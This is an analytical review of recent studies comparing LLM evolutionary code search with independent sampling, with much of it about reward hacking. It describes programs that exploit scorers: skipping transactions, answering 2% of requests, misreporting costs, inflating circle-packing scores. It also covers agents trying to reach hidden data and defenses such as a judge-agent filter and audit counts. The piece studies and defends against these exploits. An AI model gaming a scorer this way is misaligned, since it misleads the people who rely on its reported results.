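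However, the script had a list of established risk factors, so it wasn't searching blindly, and its construction all but guaranteed success. The result suggests that a simple program can match a language model once somebody has written down the relevant knowledge. It doesn't show how soon either would come across a flaw in a scorer while trying to do something else.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses environments that contain loopholes. Its comparison methods include an evolutionary loop and explicit prompting for a loophole. A language model writes the proposals in both, so neither can serve as a baseline of random edits.

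### Six fresh programs for the price of one edit

The most detailed figures on token use compare two ways of using a language model, evolutionary search and independent attempts. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used the logs of 600 evolutionary runs to count every token. The runs covered five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination. For comparison, the same model, GPT-5 mini, also made 8,000 independent attempts at each task from the task description alone.

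An evolutionary proposal used an average of 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Evolutionary proposals used 5.7 times as many on average, because their prompts contain the program to be edited and some earlier programs, and both grow during the run. Some proposals also needed more than one call to the model.

Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times the compute. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded independent sampling's under both ways of counting. The ranges cover the three methods, and the figures exclude exploits.

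| Task | Lead at equal candidates | Lead at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast (copying data between clouds) | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| PRISM (serving language models) | under 1% | under 1% |

Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage is often an accounting artifact. By their own figures, accounting explains less of the advantage than that, since evolution's average lead fell only from 9% to 7% when sampling got six times as many attempts. The extra attempts helped little because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised its best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

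The comparison also ends when the samples run out, at about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its final lead may be larger.

The results depend on the model too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's lead on the two mathematical tasks was again large for the Heilbronn problem and small for circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the other three tasks for the same number of tokens, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast.

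Both groups of runs used a language model, so the study measures the value of feedback. Measuring the value of the model's knowledge would require a third group of runs with random edits.

### Three transactions out of 300

The largest lead in the original logs came from an exploit in transaction scheduling, a task in which a program arranges database transactions so that they finish as soon as possible. The test has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is one million divided by one plus the total running time.

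The companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), explains the flaw. The scorer checks a schedule for repeated transactions and invalid numbering, but not for missing transactions. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. Its running time was 46, which gives a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, with a running time of 227 and a score of 4,386.

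Before the audit, AdaEvolve's score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, whether Oved and colleagues counted proposals or tokens. The two figures were the same because the search found the exploit early, with few tokens, and further tokens couldn't improve on it.

Selection then spread the trick. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the candidates had its score. Most of the exploits in that run probably descended from the first, so their number would be a poor measure of how hard the first was to find.

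To audit the programs, the team reran them and counted the transactions they placed. It went through each run in order and kept the best score that passed this check, which took about six program reruns per search instead of 200. It also dropped three runs whose best surviving programs were all exploits. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02 because its best program had left out about 45 transactions. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs placed every transaction.

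This exploit requires no knowledge of databases. An edit that makes the program return a shorter list will usually raise the score, and leaving out more transactions will usually raise it further. Because small steps lead to the flaw, random edits should be able to find it too. Nobody has tried this, but random edits would use no tokens and might well cost less than a language model if the scorer is cheap enough to run.

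### Early in two runs, never in 38

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of the exploit. AdaEvolve reached its best score on this task by iteration 40, so the successful runs found it early. The other 38 ran for 200 iterations without finding it. Across all 40 runs, AdaEvolve needed roughly 3,800 proposals per discovery, or about 125 million tokens.

Independent sampling apparently never found the exploit, since a single program that used it would have brought the ratio of 5.06 close to 1. This is weak evidence that feedback sped up the discovery, because a sampler with a hit rate of one in 3,800 would still have about a one in eight chance of missing the flaw in all 8,000 attempts.

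The number of runs also affects whether anyone notices the flaw. A team that picked one of the 40 AdaEvolve runs at random would have a 5% chance of seeing the extreme exploit. The chance would be 15% with three runs and 44% with ten. Most published comparisons use one to three runs, according to Oved and colleagues.

The two runs with exploits also inflated AdaEvolve's average. At one run per method, AdaEvolve ranked first with an expected score of 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploits scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would have ranked it last.

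Other flaws turned up at very different rates. On PRISM, the highest-scoring program in 22 of 120 runs answered only 2% of requests. The logs recorded this share, so Oved and colleagues could exclude those programs without running them again. On Cloudcast, two of 113 winning programs sent no data and two others misreported the price of sending it. The scorers for the two mathematical problems checked the output themselves, and none of the winners exploited them.

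Changing the model may also change the rate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs for transaction scheduling placed every transaction. With GPT-5 mini, three of 120 runs ended in an exploit. At that rate, 118 runs would produce no exploits about 5% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

The starting program can also affect the result. Poudel and colleagues, searching for ways to save memory, started one run from a program unlike any of the good ones. In 500 iterations, no candidate reached the 45 points needed to pass the first stage of scoring, and the best scored 6.2. A program that kept the whole cache would probably have passed, so this run seems to have missed the exploit that other runs found.

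### When simple sampling keeps up

Like Oved and colleagues, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that evolution adds little on many tasks. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, they tested three methods, with a budget of $20 each, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. The first method was independent sampling. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. The third was ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system.

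Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random selection did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily shift by one or two. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could run on many processors at once.

Gideoni and colleagues used different units for different tasks. In machine-learning competitions, they gave each method 24 hours. The method with random selection matched or beat a specialized evolutionary system on six of the ten competitions, and independent sampling did so on three. In another test, the methods designed sequences of model calls for answering mathematics questions. There the limit was the number of designs a team could afford to score, because each evaluation typically costs $1 to $10.

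In one case, changing the scorer mattered more than changing the search. When the researchers reformulated a mathematical problem, all three methods improved on the previous best bound, from 0.3521 to 0.3482. This was a real improvement rather than an exploit, but it fits the view that the scorer can matter more than the proposer. None of these tests counted exploits.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) found a clearer benefit from feedback in a search for programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among several services. In the harder simulation, four services had guaranteed targets that the network couldn't meet simultaneously, and the program received each channel's state one step late.

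Each run had 64 proposals. Plain prompting generated all 64 from the task description and kept the best. Evolution generated 16 the same way, then made 48 edits to high-scoring programs. The prompts for these edits included the score and a summary of each parent's behavior. Plain prompting gained little after its first few proposals, while evolution kept improving. On simulated conditions not used in either search, the average scores over ten runs were 0.158 for prompting and 0.327 for evolution, a gap of about twice its standard error.

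These runs had equal numbers of proposals, but not of tokens. If an edit took six times as many tokens as a fresh program, evolution would have used nearly five times as many tokens as prompting. The real difference was probably smaller, since each prompt contained only one earlier program. Prompting had also almost stopped improving, so more samples might not have closed the gap.

Without a good starting program, neither kind of search beat a rule written by an expert, which scored 0.613. Evolution that started from the expert's rule reached 0.677. A long series of edits thus helps on some tasks, as it did on the Heilbronn problem, and feedback may likewise help a search find a flaw that takes many edits to reach.

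### Work that the candidate count misses

Token and candidate counts can also diverge when the proposer is an agent that runs its own experiments. In AgenticEvolve, a system built by Peng and colleagues, an agent can write and run up to ten test scripts before each official submission, but the scorer counts only the submission.

One agent used its ten scripts to study the bin-packing rule that prefers the tightest fit. It generated 400 sequences of items, measured where the rule wasted space, wrote a new rule with 13 adjustable numbers and tuned those numbers on the sequences. Its first submission cut the excess over the lower bound on bins from 6.6% to 5.4%. By the official count, this improvement took one candidate.

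The gap is wider when the agent has the scorer's data. Peng and colleagues also tested systems on twelve problems that ask for the equation behind a set of measurements. In one, the hard part was finding the frequency of a repeating influence on population growth. Two of AgenticEvolve's three agents used scripts to scan possible frequencies and got the equation right on their first submission. An otherwise identical system without scripts tested frequencies through official submissions and found the right one on its 107th.

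Over all twelve problems, AgenticEvolve made 316 submissions and the version without scripts made 3,988, almost 13 times as many. The version without scripts cost less than twice as much, at $12.12 compared with $6.54. Another agent system, SR-Scientist, called the official scorer 83 times and its analysis tool 5,421 times.

Prices can reverse the ranking. With one model, a run of AgenticEvolve on bin packing cost about a third as much as a run of OpenEvolve, but with another it cost more than six times as much. AgenticEvolve's agents resend a long conversation with every request, and providers charge very different rates for repeated text.

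The equation problems were also given to PySR, a genetic programming system that searches by random changes and uses no language model. PySR goes through more than 100,000 candidates in its first iteration, and it had 125 iterations per problem. It recovered one of the twelve equations, while AgenticEvolve recovered eleven, some with negligible extra terms. The budgets weren't matched, each system had one run per problem, and the problems contained no planted flaw. Still, a system using knowledge and experiments did better here than one making far more blind attempts.

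Hidden experiments can make a long search for an exploit look like prior knowledge. An agent with a copy of the scorer could try hundreds of tricks in its scripts and submit only the one that works, so the log would show an exploit at the first candidate. In a similar case, Peng and colleagues report that agents in their final runs tried to reach hidden data, both through scripts and through candidate programs. An audit found no successful attempt.

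### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

Vesper, a search system built around coding agents, is designed to stop exploits from spreading as they did in the scheduling run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a second agent that reads each program after scoring and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. If the second agent suspects an exploit, the program can't become a parent.

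The test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best legitimate solutions reach about 2.636. Without the second agent, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs that scored more than ten billion.

With the second agent in place, it flagged 7.8% of that model's programs as exploits, and 16.6% when the proposing agents could also look up the history of earlier attempts. It flagged none from a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, in either setting. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit scorers more often, but they compared only two models, with two runs per setting. They also relied on another language model, the same small one throughout, to judge which programs were exploits.

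Because flagged programs couldn't become parents, these rates probably contain fewer copies than the counts from the scheduling run. They are much higher than AdaEvolve's one discovery in 3,800 proposals. At 7.8%, a run produced about one exploit per 1.5 million tokens, or $15. The rates may be higher partly because Vesper's agents work in a folder that holds the scoring code, while the models in the study by Oved and colleagues returned a program and never opened the scorer. None of the 120 winning circle packings in that study was an exploit.

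The benefit of the filter for honest search is less clear. Ishibashi and colleagues write that GPT-5.2-Codex did better with it, but their table shows the same best score of 2.63599 with and without it when agents couldn't see the history. When they could, the score was slightly lower with the filter. The unfiltered figures leave out every score above 3, a simple rule that works here because no valid packing could score that high. Checking each program used tokens, so the runs with the filter produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

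On this problem, the choice of unit didn't change which system scored higher. With the same model and 40 million tokens, Vesper without the filter wrote 452 programs and reached 2.636, while OpenEvolve wrote 1,510 and reached 2.541. When OpenEvolve used a cheaper model and the same amount of money as Vesper, it wrote 4,239 programs but still reached only 2.502.

A second agent isn't always necessary. Oved and colleagues point out that they could have avoided all of their repeat runs by storing one number per candidate, the share of the work it actually did. Poudel and colleagues propose a similar check for the memory-saving task: the scorer would reject any program that returns the wrong number of tokens. Such a check takes almost no computation per candidate, but someone has to know what to count.
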